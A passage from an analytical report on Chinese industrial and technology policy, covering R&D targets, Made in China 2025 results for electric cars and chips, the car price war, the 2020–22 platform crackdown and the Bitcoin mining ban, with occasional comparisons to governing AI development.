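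More recent growth in R&D spending does not look like a response to a target either. Centrally owned state firms, the companies Beijing can most easily instruct, spent 1.1 trillion yuan on R&D in 2025, more than a quarter of the national total. But Xinhua's *China's SOEs administered by central government expand R&D investment* (2026) reports that they had spent more than 1 trillion yuan in each of the three previous years, so most of the increase in national spending since 2022 must have come from other organizations.

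*China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) finds that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have levelled off or fallen since about 2022. Research spending kept growing. The paper also finds that tax incentives have become more important for company research, so government support still matters.

The tax study, which examined a tax break that firms could earn, is the strongest evidence that policy raised real research. A similar effect from the national research spending target is hard to find. That target may have helped ministries argue for tax breaks and research budgets, though nobody has measured how much. Patent targets and subsidies clearly increased the number of patents, but many of the additional patents were of little use.

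Whatever the cause, Chinese research is now much stronger. *The Power of Innovation* (Kennedy, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds very large gains over two decades in both the resources China puts into innovation and the results. CGTN reports that China produces more than half of the leading applied science papers tracked by the Nature Index, and that its R&D spending as a share of GDP passed the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2025.

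The NDRC (2026) adds that China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index for the first time. The ranking is not fully independent evidence, because the index itself counts R&D spending and patents. Deals with foreign drug companies are better evidence, since the buyers risk their own money. China's State Council reports that Chinese firms made deals worth more than $130 billion in 2025 to license their drugs abroad, although such totals usually include payments due only if the drugs later succeed.

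The results vary widely by industry. Kennedy counts pharmaceuticals and electric cars as successes, and commercial aircraft and advanced chips as failures so far. He also blames support for state-owned firms, an inefficient financial system and weak rural education for holding innovation back.

### Counting research and ordering discoveries

Money, staff and patent filings can be counted if people agree on what to include. The Chinese State Council's *National 13th Five-Year Plan for S&T Innovation* (2016) included a target of 60 R&D workers per 10,000 employed people by 2020, up from 48.5. Whoever reports the figures has to decide whether an engineer who spends half the week on customer repairs counts as an R&D worker, and different people may decide differently.

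Statistical returns can be inaccurate even when no one falsifies them. Training slides in the Beijing Municipal Education Commission's *2025年科技统计工作总结与回顾* (2025), a review of the year's science statistics, say that 16 provincial education departments had to recheck their preliminary figures. In one example, R&D spending rose by 1.84% in the preliminary return and 17.64% in the full return. The slides attribute such problems to careless reporting and confusion over methods.

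Planners can also set dates for engineering projects if they already know roughly how to build them. Under the 2016 science plan, a new type of gas-cooled nuclear reactor was due to supply the grid in 2017. The reactor did so in December 2021, four years late, and anyone could see both the delay and the eventual success.

Industrial products are harder to plan because someone has to choose which ones to make. In 2015 the premier, Li Keqiang, complained that China still imported the tips of its ballpoint pens. The government gave producers more than $20 million, and two years later a state-owned steel company announced that it had mastered the process. Kennedy reports that imports of pen tips were still growing in 2023.

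Discoveries are even harder to set as targets, because nobody can describe one in advance well enough to assign it. The outline of the 15th plan (EUCLERA translation) promises "a number of major original, landmark, and leading scientific and technological achievements" by 2030. It doesn't specify how many or in which fields, so officials could claim success with almost any list. Naming the discoveries would make the promise easier to check, but officials would then be planning only for what scientists already expect to find.

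## Electric cars and chips under Made in China 2025

In May 2015 the State Council issued Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to move China's factories into more advanced products. It covered ten sectors, including electric cars and computer chips, and the state spent heavily on both. By 2025 Chinese companies led the world in electric cars, but their best chips were still at least two years behind foreign ones.

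### The targets and the results

After the plan came out, an advisory body published a technical roadmap, known as the Green Book, with more than 250 targets. The government calls them non-binding, so they resemble the anticipatory targets of the five-year plans. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025) compares the targets with the results and finds that China broadly met its goals in about half of the ten sectors. The table gives the report's figures for cars and chips. "New-energy vehicles" is the official term for battery-electric cars, plug-in hybrids and fuel-cell cars.

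| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| Sell 3 million Chinese-brand new-energy vehicles a year | 3.5 million in 2021 |
| Chinese brands to hold 80% of the home market for them | About 91% in 2024 |
| Chinese suppliers to hold 50% of the home chip market by 2020 | 16.6% in 2020 |
| Chinese suppliers to hold 50% of the home market for chipmaking equipment by 2020 | 16% in late 2024 |
| More than 14% of the world chip market by 2020 | 11% of global value added in 2022 |

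The industry reached the 2025 sales goal for electric cars four years early. The chip goals were unrealistic from the start, so missing them partly reflects the planners' optimism. Kim and Verwey (2019) note that the roadmap's goal was for Chinese chipmakers to be only one or two generations behind the leaders by 2020, and they judged that its numbers required "highly questionable assumptions".

### What counts as a Chinese chip

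According to USITO's *State Council Releases 'China Manufacturing 2025' Plan*, the plan aimed for China to make 40% of its critical basic components for industries such as aerospace, communications and railways by 2020, and 70% by 2025. Commentators often say that the plan set the 70% goal for chips, but the goals for chips were in the roadmap.

Estimates of China's chip self-sufficiency vary because analysts calculate it differently. IC Insights' *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its "Made in China 2025" Goals for ICs* (2021) put the value of chips made in China in 2020, including those from foreign-owned factories, at 15.9% of the value of all chips bought there. Much of that output came from the Chinese plants of foreign companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix, and Chinese-owned companies accounted for only about 6% of the market. The 6% figure should matter more to a government that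 fears sanctions, because foreign owners may have to comply with US restrictions.

Later estimates are higher, but they are not directly comparable.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chips made in China, as a share of its chip market, 2020 | 15.9% |
| The same, counting only Chinese-owned companies | About 6% |
| Share of China's chip needs met from domestic production, 2024 | About 33% |
| China's share of world capacity for older kinds of logic chip, 2023 | 33% |
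| Chinese chip industry's sales as a share of the world market, 2025 | 27.4% |

The 2024 figure comes from All About Industries' *Self-Sufficient China Aims to Meet 80% of Its Own Chip Needs*, and the last figure from the financial site 中财网's *中国半导体加速突围 全球份额升至27.4%* (2026). Chinese industry sales totals usually combine the revenue of chip designers, manufacturers and packagers, so they can count the same chip more than once.

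Chinese factories made 108.72 billion chips in 2015 and 484.28 billion in 2025 (Wang, 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*). Unit counts are also a poor measure of self-sufficiency, because they treat a chip that controls a washing machine as equal to one that trains an AI model. Output has clearly grown, but an official could choose a measure that makes self-sufficiency look close or one that makes it look remote.

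### Making a market for electric cars

Beijing began promoting electric cars in 2007, hoping to overtake foreign companies that led in petrol engines. From 2009 it subsidised electric buses and taxis in pilot cities, and from 2010 it extended the subsidies to private buyers. Buyers of electric cars also avoided the purchase tax. In cities that ration number plates, they could often get one without the lottery or auction that petrol-car buyers faced. Local governments bought electric buses and taxis and helped pay for charging points.

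Kennedy estimated in *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024) that China's government support for electric cars cost about $231 billion from 2009 to 2023, more than half of it in tax exemptions. Support per vehicle fell from nearly $14,000 in 2018 to less than $4,600 in 2023. The national rebate ended in 2022, but sales kept growing, so the industry no longer needed at least that form of support.

The subsidies also built a battery industry. From 2015 to 2019, a car qualified only if its battery came from a maker on an approved list, and all the listed makers were Chinese. LG and Samsung had built battery plants in China but never got onto the list. Carmakers could still buy Korean batteries, but their customers would have lost rebates worth tens of thousands of yuan. CATL, a private Chinese company founded in 2011, grew under this protection to become the world's largest maker of car batteries.

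Paying subsidies per vehicle encouraged fraud. In 2016 the finance ministry inspected 90 manufacturers and named five that had improperly claimed about 1 billion yuan. Gemsea, a bus maker in Suzhou, had forged production and sales records for 1,131 vehicles and claimed 262 million yuan for them. The other four had registered buses before finishing them.

The government then withheld the subsidy on vehicles sold to companies until the buyer had driven each one 30,000 kilometres, a threshold officials later lowered to 20,000. New electric vehicles also had to send operating data to a government monitoring platform. These rules would have made it harder for Gemsea to claim subsidies for buses that did not exist, because it would have had to fake months of driving as well as a sales record.

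Local governments became investors as well as customers. In 2020 the city of Hefei, in Anhui province, led a group that put 7 billion yuan into NIO, a private carmaker that was running out of cash. NIO recovered, and the investors soon sold much of their stake back to the company at a large profit. Nanjing invested less successfully in Byton, a start-up that spent more than 8 billion yuan without putting a car on sale.

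Most of the successful companies were private. BYD, for example, sold 69,222 new-energy vehicles in 2015 and 4,272,145 in 2024, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The large state-owned carmakers had closer ties to the government, but they earned their profits from petrol cars built with foreign partners and were slower to change. Beijing favoured a type of car, paid any company that sold a qualifying model, and let buyers choose among dozens of brands. From 2018 it also allowed Tesla to build a factory in Shanghai without a Chinese partner. Tesla became a strong competitor to those brands and a demanding customer for their suppliers.

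### The price war and the campaign against "involution"

The same policies left China with more car factories than it needed. Tesla cut its Chinese prices sharply in January 2023, others followed, and in May 2025 BYD cut some models by as much as a third. Weak companies were slow to leave the market because local governments, which wanted the jobs and taxes, often rescued them.

Chinese officials call this involution (*neijuan*), meaning competition in which everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked local leaders whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. A campaign against involution was already under way. Carmakers had promised to pay suppliers within 60 days, and a revised competition law took effect that October.

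In February 2026 the market regulator issued pricing guidelines for the car industry. They forbid false promotions and selling below cost to drive out rivals, but allow ordinary discounts. Sina Finance's *监管都出手喊反内卷了，为啥汽车价格战还在升级？* (2026) reports that companies responded by keeping list prices unchanged and competing on other terms that lowered what buyers paid. In November 2026, for example, many brands cut the deposit on a five-year interest-free loan from 70,000 or 80,000 yuan to 30,000 or 40,000. Others offered trade-in payments.

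To enforce a ban on selling below cost, regulators also need to know the cost. In September 2026 the NDRC and the market regulator issued rules for calculating it, as Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026) reports. Under the rules, regulators should use the company's own production cost or, if they cannot work that out, the industry average less some allowance. The first method depends on the company's own accounts, and the second could penalise a company for being unusually efficient. An NDRC official said that the campaign was showing results but that irrational competition remained prominent in some industries.

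Five weeks later, officials from four government departments were still urging more than 30 carmakers to resist irrational competition, according to Xinhua's *China urges automakers to resist irrational competition, ensure product safety* (2026). Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China's Auto Industry* (2026) reports that the industry's profit margin fell from 4.3% in 2024 to 4.1% in 2025 and 3.3% in the first three quarters of 2026. September's margin was 1.4%, the lowest for any month on record.

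*China's auto supply chain shifts from price wars to value competition* (Shu, 2026) reports that the price war was cooling as regulators tightened their oversight, which relieved pressure on parts makers. Yicai's figures partly support this view. Revenue per vehicle rose 5.8% in the first three quarters while costs rose 7%, so falling prices cannot fully explain the lost profit, although revenue per vehicle may have risen because buyers chose more expensive models. Cui Dongshu, who heads the China Passenger Car Association, still called price wars the root cause.

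Demand was also falling sharply, with retail car sales in October 2026 down 27.1% from a year earlier. Gasgoo's *November Auto Market Retail Sales Fall 25%, Tesla First to Extend Incentives* (2026) reports a similar fall for November. Manufacturers shipped 2.63 million passenger cars in October, but Chinese customers bought only 1.64 million. The rest went abroad or stayed with dealers. Progress toward the technological goal was still greater than ever, since new-energy vehicles made up 67.5% of October's sales.

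Whether to call this overcapacity is a political question in China. State media reject the charge, as in China Daily's *'Excess capacity' claims rejected* (2026). The economist Li argues in *Anti-Involution, Overcapacity and China's Domestic Demand Problem* (2026) that the deeper problem is weak demand at home. That argument is compatible with overcapacity in the ordinary sense, the ability to make much more than customers will buy at a price that covers costs. Weak demand is harder to blame for the surplus of solar panels, because China makes five to eight times as many as it is projected to need at home, according to Sorensen in *China Says It Has Too Much Competition*.

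Beijing has avoided the most direct remedy, closing factories. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026) finds that the government instead continues to support industries under severe price pressure and pushes them to upgrade their technology. So far, the government has found it much easier to speed up private carmakers than to make them compete less fiercely. A government that asked rival AI developers to slow down would also need a measure they could not sidestep the way the carmakers sidestepped the rules on prices.

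### The Big Fund and the failed factories

An advanced chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to earn anything, so rebates for buyers would not have built one. Beijing relied more on guidance funds, government-backed investment funds that buy stakes in companies. Their designers hoped that fund managers would choose more carefully than ministries handing out grants. State investment through such funds, in all industries, grew more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020, according to Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025), in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*

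The best known of these funds is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in a second round in 2019 and 344 billion in a third in 2024. *Big Fund* (2025), The Wire China's translation of the official goals behind the fund, lists large-scale production of 16- or 14-nanometre chips by 2020 as one of them. The nanometre figure names a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean denser, more capable chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, started producing at 14 nanometres in late 2019, but in small volumes.

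A few people had great power because they chose which companies got so much money. In July 2022 the Party's anti-corruption agency announced investigations of Ding Wenwu, who ran the Big Fund, and Lu Jun, the former head of the company that managed its investments. Authorities also investigated Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company that had grown by borrowing and then defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In May 2025 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for corruption.

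Local officials lost public money, though not necessarily through corruption. In 2017 founders with no track record in the industry set up Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing and promised a 128-billion-yuan project to make 14-nanometre and then 7-nanometre chips. A district government in Wuhan paid 200 million yuan for a 10% stake, while the private majority owner reportedly paid nothing.

Hongxin hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former research chief at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. In December 2019 it held a ceremony to welcome a machine from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. Within weeks Hongxin pledged the unused machine to a bank as security for a loan of about 580 million yuan. The district admitted in July 2020 that the project might stall for lack of money, and in early 2021 the company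 dismissed its staff without having made a chip for sale. Officials had seen Hongxin hire a famous executive and take delivery of an ASML machine, but neither was evidence that it could make chips.

In October 2020 the NDRC complained that companies with no experience, technology or skilled staff were rushing into the chip industry, and warned that whoever backed a project would be held responsible for it. By 2024 state-led investment in chips had passed $150 billion, about three times what the United States set aside for chip production in its CHIPS and Science Act.

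### Progress under export controls

The United States restricted sales to the telecoms and electronics company Huawei in 2019, and the next year it stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. It blacklisted SMIC in December 2020. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and the tools for making them, to China. ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, has never had permission to ship one to China.

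In August 2023 Huawei nevertheless released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Neither company explained how SMIC had made the chip, but TechInsights, a Canadian company, took the phone apart and identified the manufacturing process, so the evidence did not depend on Chinese claims. SMIC had used older lithography machines and exposed some layers of the chip several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. TSMC had been mass-producing 7-nanometre chips since 2018.

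China has made more progress with older chips, which cars, appliances and power grids use in huge numbers. Hsiao's *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (2026) finds that Chinese factories can now fill their capacity, raise prices and make money from these chips. They still lag in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and the most advanced manufacturing.

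SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8% of it from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). The memory maker CXMT, which the city of Hefei helped found, reported revenue more than seven times that of a year earlier. The company attributed the growth both to higher output and to a worldwide shortage that had pushed up prices (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*).

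Chinese toolmakers have also gained market share, supplying about 35% of the equipment that chip factories in China installed in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). Their share varies widely by type of equipment. In 2023 they met less than 10% of domestic demand for equipment to make 20- to 14-nanometre chips.

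### Huawei's AI chips and the 2026 electronics plan

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, and held 28% of the Chinese market, according to 中财网's *DeepSeek生产级推理落地 昇腾出货翻倍带动产业链上行* (2026). DIGITIMES's *中國AI晶片加速自主化 2026年本土方案比重望突破50%* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese designs would make up more than half of the AI chips shipped in China in 2026. Some of the demand comes from government pressure. Liu's *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (2026) cites market sources who say Beijing has directly pressed large AI companies to buy domestic chips.

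DeepSeek, a private AI developer, provides the best public evidence that the chips work. In December 2026 it released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial customer traffic. During a two-hour sample, the model typically began its answer within 277 milliseconds. DeepSeek chose the sample, and the system had already processed most of the input and stored the results. The figures therefore show that the service is usable, but not how Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's.

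Running a finished model is easier than training a new one. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, June 2026) reported that Huawei's chips had helped refine a DeepSeek model after its main training, but that Chinese chipmakers were struggling with training in general. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) argues that the two companies need each other because DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it wants and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory of its own to prove its chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028.

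In September 2026 the government published a five-year plan for electronics manufacturing that puts chips first among its tasks. According to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026), the plan covers every stage from design software to packaging and supports AI clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Its main targets are revenue of more than 30 trillion yuan by 2030 and research spending equal to 3.5% of revenue.

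The target of 30 trillion yuan in revenue in 2030 is not demanding. The industry earned 9.41 trillion yuan in the first half of 2026, 18.5% more than a year before. Doubling that gives 18.8 trillion for the year, after which growth of about 12% a year would be enough. Revenue from higher prices would count toward the target as much as revenue from better products. The more ambitious goal of 80% self-sufficiency in chips by 2030 came from 13 company executives, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026).

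### What the support achieved and what it cost

Economists have tried to separate the effect of Chinese industrial policy from what would have happened anyway. The most complete attempt concerns shipbuilding, which Beijing singled out for support in 2006. Shipyards received about 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) in subsidies between 2006 and 2013.

Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur studied China's support for shipbuilding in *China's Industrial Policy* (2019). The government does not publish most of the subsidies, so they modeled shipyards' decisions to infer how much cheaper it had become to open, expand and run one. They estimate that the policy raised investment by 140%, more than doubled the rate at which new shipyards opened and increased China's share of the world market by about 40%. Most of that gain was business taken from other countries' shipyards. Chinese shipbuilders' extra profit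 was much smaller than the subsidies.

Support for new entrants was the most wasteful kind, because it attracted small, inefficient yards that later stood idle. The economists calculate that the government could have avoided much of the waste by supporting the more productive yards and spending more in downturns, when building was cheap.

Branstetter, Li and Ren looked for a wider effect in *Picking Winners?* (2022), using the direct subsidies that companies listed in China reported from 2007 to 2018. Subsidies tended to go to less productive companies, whose productivity then grew more slowly. Even grants for research or new equipment were not associated with faster productivity growth. Subsidised companies employed more people, which may have been what local officials wanted.

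These results are weaker evidence about cause than the shipbuilding study, since officials may have been rescuing companies already in trouble. They also leave out benefits to anyone outside the companies. A subsidised battery maker might earn little and still make electric cars cheaper for buyers.

*Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) uses language models to classify about three million central, provincial and city documents from 2000 to 2022. It traces how priorities pass from the centre to local governments and spread between regions, and links this imitation to overcapacity and to industries in unsuitable places. It is safe for local officials to copy a list their superiors wrote, even if hundreds of others copy it too. Local governments later built AI data centres in the same way, and many stood unused.

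The Wire China reports that Craig Allen, then president of the US-China Business Council, asked the governor of Anhui, a largely rural province, about his economic goals. The governor listed semiconductors, robotics, aerospace and most of the other industries in Made in China 2025. The answer surprised Allen, but Hefei, Anhui's capital, rescued NIO and helped to found CXMT. Some of the investments copied from the national plan succeeded, which helps explain why officials keep making them.

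Judgements of the whole plan depend on what it was meant to achieve. Mischer (2025), in *Made in China 2025*, credits the plan with driving industrial upgrading in many of its ten sectors and thinks Xi surely believes China is on the right track. Boullenois and colleagues also find large gains in capability, but they describe "profound waste" from duplicated local projects and note that productivity growth across the economy has stagnated. They wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members compete with Chinese companies, but the economic studies reach similar conclusions.

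The state did change what China makes. The battery rule and the rebates almost certainly brought the electric-car industry forward by years. There is much less evidence that the country as a whole got its money back, but leaders who mainly wanted to depend less on foreigners may not judge the policy by that.

### Why cars succeeded and advanced chips did not

Boullenois and colleagues find that Chinese companies advanced most in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large market at home or were too new to have an established leader. Chipmaking also needs a lot of capital and has a huge Chinese market, so only the third condition can explain the difference between the two industries. In 2015 no company had long experience of making cheap electric cars in large numbers, whereas TSMC, Samsung and Intel had been making chips for decades.

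The technology for electric cars was also known, and the task was to make batteries and motors cheaper, which companies could do by producing more of them. In chips, the planners set a fixed goal while the leading chipmakers kept advancing. SMIC reached 14 nanometres at about the planned date, but TSMC began mass production at 5 nanometres in 2020.

Dozens of companies could try to make an electric car, so China lost little when Byton failed. Very few companies can make an advanced chip, and all of them depend on a handful of equipment suppliers. If SMIC had failed, no other Chinese company could have replaced it soon.

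Beijing could also protect its battery makers more easily than its chipmakers. Carmakers forced to use Chinese batteries could still sell their cars to Chinese buyers. Factories making phones and laptops for export needed the best chips available, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission notes that policymakers were unwilling to put up barriers that might have cut off the supply. American export controls later gave Chinese chipmakers some of this protection. The controls denied them the best tools but also gave Chinese customers a strong reason to buy from SMIC and Huawei.

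The controls have probably widened the gap in the most advanced chips. They cannot explain why China missed its 2020 targets by so much, because the broad restrictions on chipmaking tools came only in 2022.

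## The crackdown on platform companies and the ban on Bitcoin mining

China's planning has mostly aimed to speed up development, but from 2020 to 2022 the government held back two mostly private digital industries. It restrained platform companies, which run online services such as shopping, payments and ride-hailing, and banned Bitcoin mining, in which people run computers to earn newly created bitcoins.

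### From Ant Group to the games limits

In November 2020, 48 hours before trading was due to begin, regulators stopped Ant Group, the payments and lending affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, from listing its shares. The listing would have been the world's largest. Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, had criticised China's financial regulation in a speech in late October, and many foreign newspapers described the halt as punishment for the speech.

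The dispute began before the speech, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang told The Wire China. The central bank had been tightening its rules for financial technology companies since 2018. Ant arranged consumer loans with money from state-owned banks, which left the banks with most of the risk. The central bank wanted Ant to put up more of its own capital.

In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its annual sales, for forcing merchants to sell only on its site. That October the regulator fined the food-delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan.

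The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York at the end of June 2021, against the advice of Chinese regulators. Within days the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, opened a cybersecurity review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. By the end of the year Didi had announced it would leave the New York exchange.

Other orders covered whole industries. In July 2021 the Party and the State Council told companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profits, and barred them from raising money on stock markets. In August the games regulator restricted under-18s to playing online only from 8 to 9 pm on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

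### Legal and informal tools

Regulators used competition law, financial rules and cybersecurity reviews. The main new instrument was a set of antitrust guidelines for platforms, which took effect on 7 February 2021. They restrict when platforms can price-discriminate, favour their own products or buy other companies.

Companies also made large changes that look voluntary. In December 2021 Tencent, the games and messaging company, cut its stake in the retailer JD.com from 17% to 2.3%. A month later ByteDance, which owns TikTok, disbanded its investment department. *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) lists both steps alongside the fines in a table of punishments and actions.

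State funds also bought "golden shares", tiny stakes that come with a seat on the board of a subsidiary. The state's director can veto some decisions, including mergers and listings, and helps appoint an editor who oversees content. Zhang told The Wire China that these stakes are mostly in social media and video companies, and that outsiders tend to exaggerate the directors' influence.

Companies gave in quickly partly because they had little chance of winning in court. Zhang warns in *Agility Over Stability* (2021) that weak judicial oversight also makes it easier for agencies to overreach.

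### Why regulation swings

Zhang explains the campaign through the incentives of the top leaders, the regulators, the companies and the public. The leaders have great power but little detailed knowledge, so they rely on regulators to tell them what is going wrong. The regulators answer to the leaders and avoid anything that might look like resistance to current policy.

In 2015 the Chinese government was pursuing "Internet Plus", a policy first proposed by Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, to spread digital technology through older industries. Agencies were therefore reluctant to act against internet companies, even when competitors complained. Zhang says in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* that officials let Alibaba and Tencent buy other companies with little scrutiny for more than a decade. Censorship muted public complaints, so leaders were slow to learn how serious the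 problems had become.

Once the leaders demanded action, the same officials had reason to go too far. Harsh enforcement showed their loyalty, and an agency that held back risked losing authority to a more aggressive one. Zhang compares the result to "bang-bang control", an engineering term for a controller with only two settings. For example, a heater that is always either off or at full power lets the room get too cold and then makes it too hot.

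This is the principal–agent problem again, but the regulators could leave their superiors uninformed by not investigating, without lying as local officials had about grain. Zhang's account explains the timing and harshness of the campaign well, and she finds the same pattern in China's pandemic measures and its restrictions on property developers. Her account is less useful for forecasting, because she doesn't say how bad a problem must become before the leaders step in.

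### The cost to investment

The campaign cost technology companies more than $1 trillion in market value, according to The Strategist. Share prices also reflect fear of further action and the state of the wider economy, so the figure does not measure lost output.

Rong and colleagues measured the effect on new companies. They divided 168 industries into 41 where six large platform companies had a strong presence and 127 where they did not, leaving out industries that Made in China 2025 favoured. They compared how the two groups changed from the year before the antitrust guidelines to the year after. The data cover 19,196 new companies and 16,984 investments.

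Rong, Sokol and colleagues report in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship* that monthly investments in the affected industries fell by 22.66% relative to other industries, and the number of new companies by 17.37%, even though the crackdown was supposed to make room for newcomers. Most of the drop in investment was in early-stage funding. Founders who did start companies in these industries tended to avoid business models like those of the big platforms.

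The estimate probably includes the effects of policies other than the guidelines, because the 41 industries include education and games, which the government restricted in the same year for other reasons. The comparison also exaggerates the total loss if investors moved money from the affected group to the other. Suppose each group receives 100 million yuan a month and investors then shift 10 million. The groups now receive 90 million and 110 million, a gap of 20 million, although total investment has not changed. Leaving out the industries in Made in China 2025 reduces this problem, because much of the money probably went to them.

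Investment was still falling long after the campaign. KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda* reports that venture capital and private equity investment was 38.7% lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier. Groenewegen-Lau, in *DeepSeek's success masks China's weakening innovation model*, blames the crackdown together with slow growth and the trade and technology conflict with the United States, but nobody has separated the effects of the three.

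### A success on its own terms

Investment may be the wrong way to judge the crackdown if the government was willing to lose some investment. Creemers (2023), in *The Great Rectification*, treats the campaign as a policy programme with six goals: to manage economic risks, keep control of content, respond to social concerns, correct market imbalances, reduce foreign risks and support the development of technology. He finds that it led to heavy penalties and changed what companies said and did.

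Much of the programme succeeded by that standard. Jack Ma gave up control of Ant, and Didi agreed to leave New York. Investors also turned from consumer apps to the technologies Beijing wanted, according to a summary of Zhang's book *High Wire* by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2024). State funds and American export controls were pushing money towards chips at the same time, so the crackdown was only one reason for that shift.

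The government did worst on market imbalances. Zhang told The Wire China that Alibaba and Didi had lost a little market share but that competition had hardly changed. New data rules raised costs for all companies, and small ones could least afford the increase. Zhang sees few if any benefits from the campaign. Her view is compatible with Creemers' account, because she mainly asks whether consumers and investors gained, while the six goals he describes are the state's.

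### The reversal

The government relaxed the crackdown when the economy weakened. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates the "Crackdown Era" from 2020 to late 2022 and says that officials then loosened restrictions to boost growth. Global Neighbours' *Tightening the Rule Book to Make China's Internet Platforms Fairer* reports that China's leaders, at their annual economic conference in late 2022, urged platforms to contribute more to development, jobs and international competitiveness. Fortune (2025) reported that Pony Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, sat side by side at a summit for technology leaders in February 2025.

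The Chinese government continued to regulate technology companies. Caixin Global (2025) describes renewed scrutiny of platforms' pricing, algorithms and treatment of workers. Beijing has since vetoed the $2 billion sale of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, to the American company Meta.

The 15th five-year plan endorses part of the pattern that Zhang criticises. It calls for "trigger-based regulation" of new industries, which she explains in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) as letting a technology develop and stepping in quickly when concrete risks appear. She adds that regulators have been similarly tolerant of generative AI. This approach suits problems that appear while there is still time to correct them, such as unfair treatment of merchants, but it would help little against an AI system whose first visible failure was a disaster.

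### Why Bitcoin mining resembles AI training

A Bitcoin miner's computer repeatedly combines a guess with a batch of recent payments, runs the result through a fixed formula and checks whether the output falls below a threshold. The first miner to succeed adds the batch to Bitcoin's public ledger and earns new bitcoins. The software adjusts the threshold so that somebody succeeds about every ten minutes, however many machines are running. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) puts miners' worldwide computing power at close to 800 exahashes, or 800 quintillion guesses, per second.

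Serious Bitcoin miners, like AI developers, use specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A government trying to stop either mining or AI development would look for similar evidence, such as chip purchases and unusual power use.

The machines are also easy to move. Before the ban, Chinese miners moved them to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season and back to coal-rich Xinjiang in the dry season. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that during the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

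Bitcoin mining is easier to hide than large-scale AI training. Each mining machine guesses independently, so a small site earns its share as reliably as a large one. The chips in a large AI training run have to exchange data constantly, which favours big sites. A later section covers how visible those sites are.

### China's share before and after the ban

Beijing said it banned Bitcoin mining to protect financial stability and conserve energy. Inner Mongolia, which had missed its energy targets, announced in early 2021 that it would close its mines. In May a State Council committee called for a national crackdown, and other provinces shut mines over the following weeks. A blanket ban followed in September.

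The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance produced the best-known estimates of where Bitcoin mining took place. It got its data from four mining pools that together had about 37% of the world's mining power. Mining pools combine the work of many miners and share out the rewards. The four pools reported where their members' machines appeared to be, based on the machines' internet connections.

The table's figures up to January 2022 are Cambridge's. CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) gives the June 2021 figure. The last two figures come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by a company that sells services to miners.

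| Date | China's share of world mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| June 2021 | 34.3% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% |

China's share had fallen by well over a third before the national crackdown began, so the ban cannot take credit for the whole decline.

The zero is almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) points out that nobody could have rebuilt a fifth of the world's mining capacity in a month. It suggests that many Chinese miners carried on in July and August but made their machines appear to be abroad, then stopped hiding their location once they felt safer. The same disguise would explain why the data put 3% of world mining in Germany, where the Centre's researchers know of no significant mines.

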